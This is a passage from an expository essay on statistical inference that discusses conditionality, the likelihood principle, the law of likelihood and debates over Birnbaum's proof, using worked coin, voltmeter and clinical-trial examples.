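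The weak conditionality principle does not help the engineer, however. The experiment used a meter that stopped at 100, with no working substitute, so any tube above 100 would have read 100. If the second meter breaks down at random, for reasons unrelated to the tubes, the principle requires the statistician to base the analysis on that meter's actual condition that day, as the statistician did after the telephone call.

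Cox's rule doesn't allow the statistician to go further and consider only samples in which no reading reaches 100, because whether a reading reaches 100 is evidence about the mean. With 25 tubes and a standard deviation of 4, the probability that at least one reading reaches the limit is about 1.4 per cent if the mean is 87 and 94 per cent if it is 95. So someone who accepts Cox's solution to the two-instrument problem still has to reanalyse the voltages.

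Another reply to the engineer is that the meter's range limited what the experiment could have detected, even if no tube's voltage exceeded that range. This fits Mayo's principle that inference requires the error probabilities of the process that generated the data. It also fits the idea of a severe test, because data that agree with a claim are poor support for it if the apparatus could not have shown anything else.

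That is often true, but it is less convincing for this meter. If a thermometer's scale ends at 37 degrees, a reading of 37 cannot rule out a fever. If it reads 36.4, the patient has no fever, and the missing part of the scale makes no difference. Every voltmeter reading is like the 36.4, because a tube above 100 volts would have read 100. Severity is also almost unchanged, since the claim that the mean is below 90 volts has a severity above 0.999 whether or not the second meter works.

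The reply would be much stronger if the meter had skipped every tube above 100 without leaving any record. The engineer could then have recorded the same 25 readings from a batch with many high-voltage tubes. But the likelihood function would change too, because the chance of recording any given reading would depend on how many tubes the meter had skipped, so likelihood and Bayesian statisticians would also correct for the skipping. The meter's limited range is a good reason to buy a better one before the experiment, but it is harder to see why it should alter the interval once every tube has given an exact reading.

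A strict follower of Neyman and Pearson can instead decline to condition. Lehmann and Romano (2022), in *Conditional Inference*, ask whether a statistician should choose the procedure that is best on average over both experiments or the one that is best given the experiment selected. They answer that this depends on the context and cannot be settled within the model. Cox accepted the unconditional test for someone who wants a rule with specified long-run properties, though he doubted that those properties were sensible in his example. According to Error Statistics, Lehmann put conditioning ahead of average power in scientific work, but allowed that average behaviour may matter in some acceptance sampling of goods.

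A factory that tests a batch of tubes every day might well take the unconditional view. Suppose its second meter is out of order one day in ten. If the true mean were 100, the ordinary interval would cover it on about 90 or 91 per cent of days, so the factory would need a slightly wider interval to reach 95 per cent over the year. If it used this interval every day, the engineer would not need a second analysis after learning that the meter was broken. But the width of the interval would then depend on how often the meter breaks down on other days, when the factory is testing other tubes, so an engineer who objected to one broken meter affecting the analysis would probably still object.

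### Experiments that would have gone ahead

In the voltmeter story, the number of tubes is fixed, and only the way the meter recorded them could have been different. Other unobserved outcomes depend on whether anyone would have collected more data. Chugg and colleagues call questions about further data inter-experiment counterfactuals, and questions about what else could have happened within one experiment intra-experiment counterfactuals.

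In one example, researchers run a clinical trial with 50 patients, planning to use a significance level of 0.05. They get a p-value of 0.1, which is promising but not conclusive. Their manager is encouraged and pays for 30 more patients. The researchers now cannot pool the data from all 80 patients and calculate an ordinary p-value, because they would not have recruited the extra 30 if the results from the first 50 had been different.

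In a variation, the researchers tell the manager only that the result is promising but not conclusive. The manager offers to pay for 30 more patients, but cancels after hearing that the p-value was 0.1. The trial ends with 50 patients, as planned. Chugg and colleagues say the p-value is still invalid, because with other data the manager would have paid for the extra patients.

They call a p-value valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that it falls at or below any given threshold is no greater than that threshold. For example, it can be 0.05 or less at most 5 per cent of the time. Suppose the manager would have paid for 30 more patients whenever the first p-value was between 0.05 and 0.1, and the researchers would then have recalculated it from all 80. If the drug does nothing, 5 per cent of such trials reach 0.05 with the first 50 patients and roughly another 1 per cent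 with the extra 30, for a total of about 6 per cent.

The reported 0.1 is not too small, however. Under this rule, fewer than 10 per cent of trials of a useless drug end with a p-value of 0.1 or less, because some p-values that are that low after 50 patients rise above 0.1 again after 80. The guarantee fails at 0.05, a threshold this trial never reached. To know the true error rates, a reader of the report would have to know what the manager would have done with every other possible result. Chugg and colleagues point out that this is often unknowable, and may not even be a meaningful question.

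The distinction matters because a method can be affected by one kind of counterfactual and not the other. E-values, a recent alternative to p-values, remain valid whatever the manager would have done, but they generally depend on whether the second voltmeter was working. Neither affects likelihood ratios. Chugg and colleagues explain this by treating the data as an event. The engineer observed that 25 tubes had certain voltages, all below 100, and that event has the same probability under a given hypothesis whether or not the meter stops at 100. A p-value also depends on how the rest of the sample space divides into possible outcomes, which depends on the meter.

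The weak conditionality principle does not justify ignoring the 80-patient trial, even though that trial never took place. The principle applies only when the choice of experiment depends on something unrelated to the parameter, and the manager's choice depended on the results of the first 50 patients, which are evidence about whether the drug works.

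## The likelihood principle and the law of likelihood

A statistician who follows Berger and Wolpert in using only the outcome that occurred still has the likelihood function. According to the likelihood principle, this function contains all the evidence the data provide about the parameter.

Suppose two experiments on the same unknown θ yield the outcomes x and y, and the probability of x is c times the probability of y for every value of θ, where c does not depend on θ. Under the likelihood principle, x and y then carry the same evidence about θ. In the coin example c is 4, so nine heads and three tails are the same evidence under either sampling plan. The proportionality has to hold for every θ in the model, so it isn't enough for two likelihood functions to be proportional at θ = 1/2 and θ = 3/4.

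### What the principle covers

Frequentists accept a weaker version of the likelihood principle that applies within a single experiment. Under the twelve-toss plan, nine heads followed by three tails has the same likelihood function as three tails followed by nine heads, so a frequentist draws the same conclusion from both. The number of heads is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once we know it, the probability of any particular order of tosses doesn't depend on θ. Mayo calls the full version the strong likelihood principle because it also equates results from different experiments. In 1962 Birnbaum argued for the strong version by combining the mild assumption of sufficiency with weak conditionality.

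The principle is also different from maximum likelihood estimation, which estimates θ as the value that maximizes the likelihood function. That value is 3/4 under both plans, so the estimate is consistent with the principle, but one can accept the principle without using the estimate. After a single toss that lands heads, for example, the estimate is θ = 1, which means the coin can never land tails, and accepting the principle doesn't require believing that.

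The principle applies only within a model, here independent tosses of a coin with a constant chance θ of heads. If all nine heads came before the three tails, most people would wonder whether the coin had changed, although the likelihood function for θ would be the same as for any other order. They would check the model by asking what kinds of records it usually produces, and the principle does not forbid this.

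The likelihood principle also does not apply before there are any data. An experimenter choosing between the two sampling plans has to average over possible outcomes, and can reasonably use power to do so. The principle leaves the choice of prior open too, but a Bayesian who uses a formal rule that picks a different prior for each sampling plan will violate it. Lecture notes from Duke University therefore list "objective" Bayesian analysis alongside classical analysis as violating the principle.

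### The law of likelihood and Royall's benchmarks

The likelihood principle treats some sets of data as equivalent evidence but does not measure how strong that evidence is. Under the law of likelihood, data favour hypothesis A over hypothesis B if they are more probable under A, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly they favour it. The philosopher Ian Hacking introduced the law under that name in 1965, and the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards (in 1972) and Royall (in 1997) built theories of evidence on it.

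Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'*, notes that Birnbaum counted the law as the second half of the principle, while many other writers treat the two separately. The distinction is useful because someone can accept the principle without measuring support as the law does. Steel, in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*, finds that the name "likelihood principle" covers two propositions and that there is a compelling Bayesian argument for only one of them, which leaves Bayesians some choice in how to measure support.

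Lew illustrates the law with a person who wakes from unconsciousness, sees rain, and finds the week's forecast on the wall. The chance of rain was 65 per cent for Wednesday, 20 per cent for Thursday and 1 per cent for Saturday. The rain therefore favours Wednesday over Thursday by a factor of 3.25, and Thursday over Saturday by a factor of 20. Each ratio compares only two days, so a forecast of 100 per cent for Friday would have made Friday the best-supported day without changing the ratio of Wednesday to Thursday.

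For the coin, under either plan, the ratio of θ = 3/4 to θ = 1/2 is

(3/4)⁹(1/4)³ ÷ (1/2)¹² = 3⁹/2¹² = 19,683/4,096, or about 4.8.

Royall interpreted such numbers by comparing them with draws from an urn that contains either only white balls or half white and half black. Each white ball drawn with replacement doubles the ratio in favour of the all-white urn. Three in a row give a ratio of 8, which Royall called fairly strong evidence, and five give 32, which he called strong. On this scale the coin record is weak evidence of bias, equivalent to a little more than two white balls in a row, whether its p-value is 0.073 or 0.033.

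In a 1962 letter to Leonard Savage, a founder of subjective Bayesian statistics, the biostatistician Jerome Cornfield asked whether a likelihood ratio of 32 means the same thing everywhere. *On becoming a Bayesian* (Greenhouse, 2012) reprints Savage's answer. Savage said that a ratio always means the same thing, the factor by which the data change the odds, but that the ratio a person should require before acting depends on the prior odds and the consequences of being wrong.

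In Savage's three examples, a woman correctly says which cup had the milk poured first in ten pairs of cups of tea, an expert on eighteenth-century music tells Mozart from Haydn in ten pairs of pages, and a drunk correctly calls ten coin tosses made in secret. In each case, ten correct answers are 1,024 times as probable from someone who is always right as from someone who is guessing. Savage said he would remain sceptical of the woman, but with a more open mind, would have no practical doubt about the music expert's ability, and would put the drunk's success down to luck.

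Frequentists object to fixed benchmarks for a different reason. Error Statistics' *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) quotes Pearson and Neyman's 1930 argument that, to tell a small ratio from a large one, "we must know how often such values appear" when the hypothesis is true. A fair coin gives a ratio of 4.8 or more in favour of θ = 3/4 in 7.3 per cent of experiments under the twelve-toss plan and 3.3 per cent under the third-tail plan. By Pearson and Neyman's standard, the same ratio is more impressive under the third-tail plan. Someone who accepts the law will say that these percentages describe the two experiments, not the observed tosses.

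### Putting a price on each error

A strict follower of Neyman can ignore the law of likelihood because it concerns evidence. But Cornfield, and Savage together with Lindley, offered an argument that starts from error rates.

Suppose the null hypothesis and a single alternative give each outcome the probabilities p₀ and p₁, and write α and β for the Type I and Type II error rates. The tester does not fix α at 5 per cent, but decides that a false rejection costs a and a missed alternative costs b, and tries to make aα + bβ as small as possible. Since α is the sum of p₀ over the rejection region R, and β is 1 minus the sum of p₁ over R,

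aα + bβ = b + the sum over R of (a·p₀ − b·p₁).

Each outcome in R adds its own term to the total, so the tester should put an outcome in R if its term is negative and leave it out if its term is positive. The term is negative when p₁/p₀ is greater than a/b. Whether to reject therefore depends only on a, b and the likelihood ratio of the observed outcome. The probabilities of the other outcomes don't affect the decision, even though the tester set out to control error rates.

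If wrongly rejecting a fair coin is four times as bad as missing a coin with θ = 3/4, the tester should reject whenever the ratio is above 4. Under both plans, this happens when there are nine or more heads. The two experimenters who wrongly rejected 7.3 and 3.3 per cent of their fair coins were both following this rule, and a tester who weighs the errors this way should accept both error rates.

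Testing everything at the 5 per cent level has the opposite effect, because the implied losses then vary with the experiment. Suppose the measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and the question is whether their mean is 0 or 1. With four measurements, a result that just reaches significance is 3.6 times as probable if the mean is 1. With 25 measurements, such a result is 72 times as probable if the mean is 0, yet the tester still rejects that hypothesis.

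Cornfield gave the name "α-postulate" to the assumption that all hypotheses rejected at the same level have equal evidence against them. *The next steps* (Etz, 2016) summarises the examples Cornfield used in 1966 to show that this assumption is false.

In 1955 Savage and Lindley worked out an argument that a tester must exchange one kind of error for the other at the same rate everywhere, even if the value of reducing one error rate seems to depend on how high the other already is. Each test can be plotted as a point with coordinates α and β. If the tester is indifferent between tests A and B, then a coin toss between A and some other test C should be as good as a coin toss between B and C. On the graph, the points for these two gambles lie half as far apart as A and B, but in the same direction. The lines joining equally good tests must therefore be straight and parallel, which amounts to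 minimising aα + bβ with a fixed ratio of a to b.

Birnbaum replied in 1977 that this reasoning works if "reject" is an action, but not if it is a report of evidence. He was indifferent between error rates of (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), but preferred (0.05, 0.05) to both because it guaranteed strong evidence for one hypothesis or the other. A coin toss between the first two tests also gives error rates of (0.05, 0.05), so his preference violates Savage and Lindley's condition.

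Lindley (1977), in *The Distinction between Inference and Decision*, answered with an experiment that has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under H₁ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Probability under H₂ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A tester who rejects H₁ on outcomes 1 and 2 has error rates of (0.1, 0), and one who rejects it only on outcome 2 has (0, 0.1). To get (0.05, 0.05), the tester has to toss a fair coin to decide whether to reject H₁ when the outcome is 1. But outcome 1 is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it is not evidence for either over the other, and the coin toss cannot turn it into strong evidence.

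One of Birnbaum's own examples of strong evidence, a rejection with error rates of 0.06 and 0.08, has a similar problem. Pratt (1977), in *'Decisions' as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's 'Confidence Concept'*, pointed out that a test with these rates can reject on a normal measurement almost halfway between the two hypothesised means, where the likelihood ratio is only 1.25. Pratt also thought that if Birnbaum had made the Savage–Lindley argument irrelevant, Birnbaum had undermined Neyman and Pearson's theory too, since both use the same formal account of a test as a decision.

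Even Lindley came to think the argument was the wrong one for settling what evidence is. Smith (1977), in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference*, called it irrelevant, and Lindley agreed, because it assumes that error rates are what matters. He preferred to argue for Bayesian inference from general requirements on consistent choice. The argument does count against the strict reading of Neyman, because Neyman himself wanted the level of a test to reflect the consequences of each error, and a casino that faces the same losses from every coin has no reason to treat identical records differently.

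### Hypotheses that fit too well

The British statistician George Barnard raised the best-known objection to the law in a 1972 review of Hacking's book. For any data there is a rival hypothesis that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". This hypothesis gives the observed tosses a probability of 1, so the law favours it over the fair coin by a factor of 4,096 and over θ = 3/4 by a factor of about 850. Hacking also came to doubt that the size of a likelihood was an objective measure of anything.

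*Likelihood and Consilience*, by Zhang and Zhang, retells Royall's answer to a playing-card version of this objection. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck and turns over the ace of diamonds. This card is 52 times as probable if every card in the deck is an ace of diamonds as it is if the deck is ordinary. Royall accepted that the card is evidence for the trick deck over the ordinary one, but denied that anyone should therefore believe in the trick deck, which was very improbable to begin with.

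The arithmetic supports him. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the deck is a trick deck, made up of 52 copies of one card, and that each card is equally likely to be the one copied. Drawing the ace of diamonds then multiplies the odds of an all-ace-of-diamonds deck against an ordinary deck by 52, and rules out the other 51 kinds of trick deck. The probability that the deck is a trick deck is still exactly 1 per cent.

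Lew instead answers that the law applies only to parameter values within one statistical model, and "whatever happened had to happen" is not a value of any parameter. This rules out Barnard's hypothesis as he stated it, but one can build a model that contains a very similar hypothesis.

Birnbaum published a counterexample to the law of likelihood in 1969, by which time he had given up the likelihood principle. An instrument takes a single reading of an unknown whole number. It is either perfect or makes errors of up to 100 in either direction. Whatever the reading is, it has probability 1 under the hypothesis that the instrument is perfect and the true number equals the reading. If the instrument is faulty, no true number gives the reading a probability above about 0.01. The likelihood ratio therefore favours a perfect instrument by a factor of at least 100, even if the instrument is faulty.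 For two hypotheses fixed in advance, the probability of a ratio of k or more against the true one is at most 1/k, but that bound doesn't apply here because the rival hypothesis is chosen to match the reading.

Lew replies that Birnbaum's question is about the instrument, so the true number is a nuisance parameter, one that affects the data but isn't of interest. He suggests counting only the different values among the readings. A single reading always gives one value, so the ratio is 1, which is the sensible answer. Two equal readings would favour the perfect instrument by a factor of at least 100, and two unequal readings would rule that instrument out.

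This works, but it requires a summary of the data that the nuisance parameter doesn't affect. Lindley pointed out that likelihood methods can do this only in special cases, whereas a Bayesian can always average over the nuisance parameter using a prior. If the true number is equally likely to be anywhere in a very wide range, averaging also gives a ratio of 1.

### Hypotheses that cover many values

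The same gap appears when we ask whether the record favours "this coin is biased towards heads" over "this coin is fair". The first hypothesis is composite, meaning that it covers many values of θ. Compared with a fair coin, the record favours θ = 3/4 by a factor of 4.8 and θ = 0.9 by 1.6, but counts against θ = 0.95 by a factor of 3. Weighting all values of θ above 1/2 equally gives an average ratio of 2.7, but those weights are effectively a prior. Without weights, the law doesn't apply to the composite hypothesis. Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) objects that Royall and others generally restrict the law to hypotheses that fix the probability of the data exactly.

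An interval is also a composite hypothesis, which is why an example Charles Stein published in 1962 is so awkward. It compares two instruments for measuring a positive quantity θ. One gives readings normally distributed around θ with a standard deviation of 1. The other can give readings up to b times as large as θ, where b is enormous, and its probability density at a reading y is proportional to exp(−8(1 − θ/y)²)/y. The 8 is chosen here for convenience. A reading of 4 gives the same likelihood function on either instrument, except at values of θ below 4/b, which the second instrument's reading rules out.

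When the ordinary instrument reads 4, the usual 95 per cent interval for θ runs from 2.04 to 5.96, or from 51 to 149 per cent of the reading. If b has about 16,000 digits, the interval from 51 to 149 per cent of the second instrument's reading contains θ only about 5 per cent of the time, because most of its readings are vastly larger than θ. A frequentist would therefore consider a reading of 4 a good measurement if it came from the ordinary instrument but nearly worthless if it came from the second.

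A defender of the principle can reply that the likelihood function never supported the whole interval. With either instrument, it favours θ = 4 over a θ close to zero by a factor of about 3,000. How far to trust the interval depends on how plausible the tiny values were beforehand. Someone who thinks θ could equally well be of any order of magnitude, down to thousands of zeros after the decimal point, should not trust the ordinary instrument's reading of 4 either, because an error of four standard deviations would be the better explanation. Someone who rules out such tiny values can trust both readings, and would recognise the second instrument's misleading readings by their size. So the two instruments give the same conclusion for any one prior, as the principle requires. But likelihoodists, who rely on likelihoods alone, cannot give this reply because it depends on a prior.

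### Forster's two directions of cause

Forster (2006), in *Counterexamples to a Likelihood Theory of Evidence*, argued that the full data can sometimes show which of two hypotheses is true when the likelihoods can't. In one of his examples, a quantity X equals 4 in all of 20 trials, while Y equals 3.5 in ten of them and 4.5 in the other ten. Under hypothesis A, nature produces Y by adding 0.5 to X or subtracting 0.5 from it, with equal chances. Under hypothesis B, it produces X from Y in the same way. A gives the Y values a probability of 1/2²⁰ given the X values, and B gives the X values the same probability given the Y values. Yet B looks wrong, because if it were true, X should have been 3 in about half of the trials where Y was 3.5, and it was always 4.

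Zhang and Zhang reply that one of these likelihoods is the probability of the Y values and the other is the probability of the X values, so the law of likelihood doesn't apply. Forster also gave a version in which both hypotheses cover all the data. Here A makes every X certain to take its observed value, B does the same for every Y, and the likelihoods are again equal. Zhang and Zhang think a tie is the right result for these hypotheses. Given the Y values, the X values favour A by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, but the Y values favour B by the same factor because B made them certain.

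This version of B is therefore another case of "whatever happened had to happen". If B instead gives Y an equal chance of being 3.5 or 4.5 in each trial, its likelihood falls to 1/2⁴⁰ and the data favour A by a million to one. This reply seems to work, but it means the verdict depends on details that someone had to add to each causal hypothesis.

### From evidence to belief

Royall's reply about the trick deck relies on separating evidence from belief. In *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* (2016), Gandenberger argues that likelihoodists who separate the two have no good way to get from assessments of evidence to belief or action without priors. In *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist* (2014), he set minimal requirements for a rule about which hypotheses to commit to, and proved that no rule based only on likelihoods can meet them.

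In the card example, suppose someone believes any hypothesis that the data favour over its rival by a factor of more than 32. Whichever card they turn over, they will believe that the whole deck consists of that card. They could predict before the draw that they would believe the deck was a trick, although one card cannot show whether it is. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because any sequence of coin tosses favours a coin fated to produce it over a fair coin, by a factor that doubles with every toss.

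In *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, Tokhadze (2022) argues that Gandenberger's criticism fails and that a broadly likelihoodist approach can guide comparative beliefs, such as the belief that one hypothesis is more credible than another, even without objectively grounded priors.

In his dissertation, *Two Principles of Evidence and Their Implications* (2015), Gandenberger describes the choice between the schools as a conflict between three things we want from a method. We want it to respect what the data mean as evidence, to guide belief or action directly, and to use only inputs that have a basis in evidence. He thinks frequentist methods fail to respect the evidence, likelihoodist methods fail to guide belief or action directly, and Bayesian methods need priors that may have no basis in evidence. He accepts this drawback of priors and favours wider use of Bayesian methods.

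## Birnbaum's theorem and whether its proof holds

The complaint that frequentist methods fail to respect the evidence assumes that the likelihood principle is true. Likelihoodists and subjective Bayesians can take the principle for granted, because their methods obey it. In 1962 Birnbaum gave frequentists a reason to accept it too, by deriving it from two premises that most of them already held, the weak conditionality principle and the sufficiency principle. Savage called the result "a landmark in statistics". If the derivation works, a frequentist who accepts both premises can no longer treat p-values as a measure of evidence.

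### The sufficiency principle

A statistic is sufficient if, once we know its value, the probabilities of the remaining details of the data do not depend on θ. The number of heads under the twelve-toss plan is an example. According to the sufficiency principle, two results of the same experiment carry the same evidence about θ if a sufficient statistic has the same value for both. Someone who hears only "nine heads" can pick one of the 220 possible orders at random, and the invented sequences have the same probabilities as real ones for every θ. The real order therefore adds no information about θ to the total.

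### The proof, applied to the coin

Suppose that a fair flip of a second coin decides which sampling plan the experimenter follows. Call this larger experiment the mixture. The record of nine heads and three tails can now arise in two ways, with these probabilities:

- the flip chooses the twelve-toss plan: ½ × 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ = 110 θ⁹(1 − θ)³
- the flip chooses the third-tail plan: ½ × 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ = 27.5 θ⁹(1 − θ)³

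Suppose an assistant reports every other result in full, but for either of these writes only "nine heads and three tails". The factor θ⁹(1 − θ)³ cancels, so the chance that this merged report came from the twelve-toss plan is 110/137.5, or 4/5, whatever θ is. The assistant's report is therefore a sufficient statistic.

Birnbaum wrote Ev(E, x) for the evidence that result x of experiment E provides about the parameter. With x standing for nine heads and three tails, the proof takes four lines:

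1. Ev(mixture, twelve-toss plan and x) = Ev(twelve-toss plan, x), by weak conditionality.
2. Ev(mixture, third-tail plan and x) = Ev(third-tail plan, x), by weak conditionality.
3. Ev(mixture, twelve-toss plan and x) = Ev(mixture, third-tail plan and x), by sufficiency.
4. Therefore Ev(twelve-toss plan, x) = Ev(third-tail plan, x).

The argument does not depend on the coin and covers every pair of results with proportional likelihoods. If the likelihoods differ by a constant factor c, the chance that a merged report came from the more probable result is c/(1 + c) for every θ, and the same four lines follow. Conversely, anyone who accepts the likelihood principle must accept both premises, because the flip only halves a likelihood and a sufficient statistic merges only results whose likelihoods are proportional.

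The mixture exists only in the proof, so nobody has to flip the second coin, and the experimenter may have decided on the third-tail plan weeks ago. Cox used conditionality to move from a mixture to the experiment that someone performed, while Birnbaum also used it to move from that experiment to a hypothetical mixture.

A frequentist can see the difficulty by calculating p-values for the mixture, either using only the plan that the flip chose or averaging over both plans.

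| P-value for a fair coin in the mixture | Flip chose twelve tosses | Flip chose the third tail | Premise violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the chosen plan | 0.073 | 0.033 | sufficiency |
| Averaging over both plans | 0.053 | 0.053 | weak conditionality |

*Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (Lincovil Curivil and Patriota, 2026) proves a general version of the lower row, showing that p-values based on likelihood ratios satisfy the sufficiency principle but violate the conditionality principle.

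### Restricting a premise

In 1970 the statistician James Durbin proposed restricting conditionality so that a researcher may condition on an ancillary statistic only if its value can be worked out from the minimal sufficient statistic, the most condensed summary of the data that loses nothing about the parameter. In the mixture, that summary merges the two results, so the outcome of the flip can't be worked out from it, and Durbin's rule forbids lines 1 and 2.

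Savage objected that a rule like this can lead to very different conclusions from experiments that differ only microscopically. Suppose the coin's chance of heads were higher by one part in a billion under the third-tail plan. The two likelihoods would no longer be exactly proportional, so the merged report would no longer be sufficient. The condensed report would have to include the result of the flip, and Durbin's rule would again allow conditioning on it. The p-value for the twelve-toss result would rise from 0.053 to 0.073 because of a difference too small to detect.

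In 1975 John Kalbfleisch restricted sufficiency instead. He would apply it only to experiments that are not themselves mixtures, so a researcher must first condition on the flip, as a frequentist who follows Cox already does. That leaves only one of the two results in the sample space, so there is nothing to merge and line 3 fails.

To make the restriction work, Kalbfleisch distinguished experimental ancillaries, which come from a real random device such as the flip, from mathematical ancillaries, which happen to have the same probabilities for every value of the parameter. But the distinction is not part of the statistical model, and Gandenberger, in *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle* (2015), doubts that anyone can formulate it precisely. He also set out to show that restrictions like Durbin's and Kalbfleisch's would not save frequentist measures of evidence anyway.

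### A proof without sufficiency

Gandenberger keeps conditionality, slightly extended to cover mixtures with any number of parts and any known chances. In place of sufficiency, he uses a premise about splitting one random step into two. Suppose a wheel has many regions of unknown size, and half of the wheel is red and half blue. You could spin it once, or you could flip a fair coin for the colour and then spin a smaller wheel that contains only the regions of that colour, in the same proportions. The premise is that the same result carries the same evidence about the sizes of the regions either way.

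The proof adapts a construction that Michael Evans, Donald Fraser and Georges Monette published in 1986. For the coin, a simplified version works as follows. Write q for 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³, the probability of the record under the third-tail plan, and imagine a wheel with these regions:

| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | q/2 | (1 − q)/2 |
| Bottom row | (1 − q)/2 | q/2 |

The top row is a half-size copy of the third-tail plan, with the actual record on the left and all other possible records on the right. Each row and each column takes up half the wheel, whatever θ is.

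Suppose the wheel stops at the top left. If we treat the choice of row as a coin flip, conditionality makes this result equivalent to the actual record under the third-tail plan. If we treat the choice of column as a coin flip, the result is equivalent to a "yes" from an experiment with two possible results, in which "yes" has probability q. So the record under the third-tail plan carries the same evidence as that "yes".

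The record has probability 4q under the twelve-toss plan. A second wheel has a one-fifth-size copy of that plan as its top row, and its left column takes up four fifths of the wheel. It links the record to the same "yes" from the same experiment. This makes the two records equivalent without merging any results. Gandenberger's version divides the wheel more finely, so a restriction like Durbin's would block the proof only in special cases. Kalbfleisch's restriction does not apply, because the proof never uses the sufficiency principle. Gandenberger assumes that each experiment has finitely many possible results, on the grounds that infinite sets of results are only convenient idealisations.

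A frequentist is still likely to object to dividing the wheel in both ways. If the coin is fair, the top-left result has a p-value of 0.033 when we condition on the row and 0.013 when we condition on the column. Gandenberger argues that having two ways to divide a wheel doesn't make either less legitimate, and intuitively it doesn't, but a frequentist who conditions has to choose between them because the p-values differ.

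### Two competing ancillary statistics

Evans (2013) centres his criticism on this problem in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?* He treats each principle as a relation, a list of pairs of results that it counts as equivalent. He then asks whether a relation that pairs A with B and B with C also pairs A with C.

Such links often can't be chained. Student A may have shared a professor with student B, and B a different professor with student C, although A and C have no professor in common. Likewise, 2 and 6 have a common factor above 1, and so do 6 and 3, but 2 and 3 don't. If we chained all such links, every whole number above 1 would be related to every other, because any x and y are both linked to their product, and the relation would no longer distinguish any pair of numbers from any other.

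Evans's example for conditionality has a parameter with two possible values and an experiment with four possible results, each a pair of numbers:

| Result | (1,1) | (1,2) | (2,1) | (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if θ = 1 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| Probability if θ = 2 | 1/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 |

The first number is 1 with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 1/2, whatever the value of θ, so both are ancillary statistics. Suppose the result is (1,1). This is twice as probable if θ = 1, so the maximum likelihood estimate is 1. How reliable is this method of estimating θ?

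If a statistician considers only results whose first number is 1, the estimate is right half the time when θ = 1 and three quarters of the time when θ = 2. If only results whose second number is 1 are considered, these proportions are 1/3 and 5/6. Conditioning on both numbers would leave only the observed result, and the pair is not ancillary. By conditionality, each of the two reduced experiments is equivalent to the full one. But no ancillary statistic links the reduced experiments directly, and Evans thinks a frequentist would be unlikely to say they contain the same information.

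Evans concludes that Birnbaum's proof needs a third premise, that anyone who accepts sufficiency and conditionality must also accept every equivalence we can reach by chaining the two together. He sees no good reason to accept this premise. He also shows that if conditionality covers every ancillary statistic, and not just the result of a coin flip, chains built from conditionality alone give the whole likelihood principle, so sufficiency is redundant.

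Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, reply that the third premise need not be assumed separately. Birnbaum's Ev assigns an inference to each experiment and result, and his principles state that certain inferences are equal. If a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. Even without Ev, they argue, a chain of equivalences contains only steps that we have already accepted. They add that sufficiency is redundant only under the version of conditionality that Evans uses, and that a proof from the weak conditionality principle still requires it.

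This reply is right about Birnbaum's wording, since "carries the same evidence as" must be transitive if read literally. But the example casts doubt on whether frequentists should have described conditioning that way. Cox advised a researcher who has used one of two instruments to disregard the other. One can accept that this improves the analysis without agreeing that the improved and unimproved analyses were equivalent. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota note that some statisticians have proposed such a one-way reading, under which conditioning refines the evidence and does not merely preserve it.

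Their own paper settles the mathematics for experiments with finitely many outcomes and parameter values. They formulated counterparts of all ten of Evans's numbered results and checked them with the proof assistant Lean. They also proved that a procedure respects conditionality, in Evans's broad sense, exactly when it respects the likelihood principle. They consider it still open whether requiring equal values of a single function Ev is the right way to express conditionality.

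Evans (2014), in his *Discussion* of Mayo's paper, offers frequentists a possible repair, which is to condition only on what all the competing ancillaries share. In his example they share nothing, so the statistician would not condition at all and would report that the estimate is right 1/2 or 2/3 of the time. He doubts that frequentists will find this appealing. Evans himself is a Bayesian and has no need to escape the likelihood principle, a form of which he derives from the rule for conditional probability.

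Peña and Berger agree that choosing between ancillaries is a serious problem for frequentists, and they know of no general rule for doing it. They also show that a tiny change to a problem can destroy ancillarity. In the earlier example, two readings were each equally likely to be θ − 1 or θ + 1, and under Cox's rule the statistician could report 50 per cent coverage when they agreed. Suppose the chance of θ + 1 is instead 1/2 + θε, where ε is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. How often the readings agree now depends on θ, so agreement is no longer ancillary and Cox's rule no longer applies, although the problem is the same for all practical purposes.

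### Mayo's two instructions

Mayo objects to the proof itself. She calls its move into an imaginary mixture "Birnbaumization". Suppose the experimenter tossed until the third tail, which came on toss 12. On her account, if we treat this as a result of the mixture and use the merged report, we must average over both plans, which gives a p-value of 0.053. Conditionality requires us to use only the plan that the experimenter followed, which gives 0.033, so we cannot satisfy both requirements for the same result.

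Mayo therefore thinks that the argument is either unsound or circular. If the two instructions disagree, the argument applies incompatible instructions to one result. If we assume that they always agree, we have assumed that the likelihood principle is never violated, which is what Birnbaum set out to prove. She concludes that a frequentist can accept both premises and still report 0.073 for one plan and 0.033 for the other.

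Several critics replied that Birnbaum's premises are claims that certain results carry the same evidence, not instructions for analysing data. Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, argues that Mayo's refutation fails because she interprets conditionality differently from Birnbaum, who meant it as a statement of equivalence. Gandenberger makes the same point about both premises. He argues that any set of such statements is consistent, because none is a claim that anything is unequal. Only the premises' "operational counterparts", as he calls them, can conflict. These are the instructions "use the distribution of the experiment performed" and "use the distribution of the sufficient statistic". A likelihoodist follows neither instruction but satisfies both premises, because the likelihood ratio of θ = 3/4 to a fair coin is 4.8 under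 either plan and in the mixture.

In Mayo's presentation, the merged report for a third-tail experiment labels the outcome with the result of the twelve-toss experiment, which nobody performed, and this makes the proof look like a trick. Bjørnstad (2014) points out that the label is arbitrary, because the report could just as well give the proportion of heads, 9/12, without mentioning either plan.

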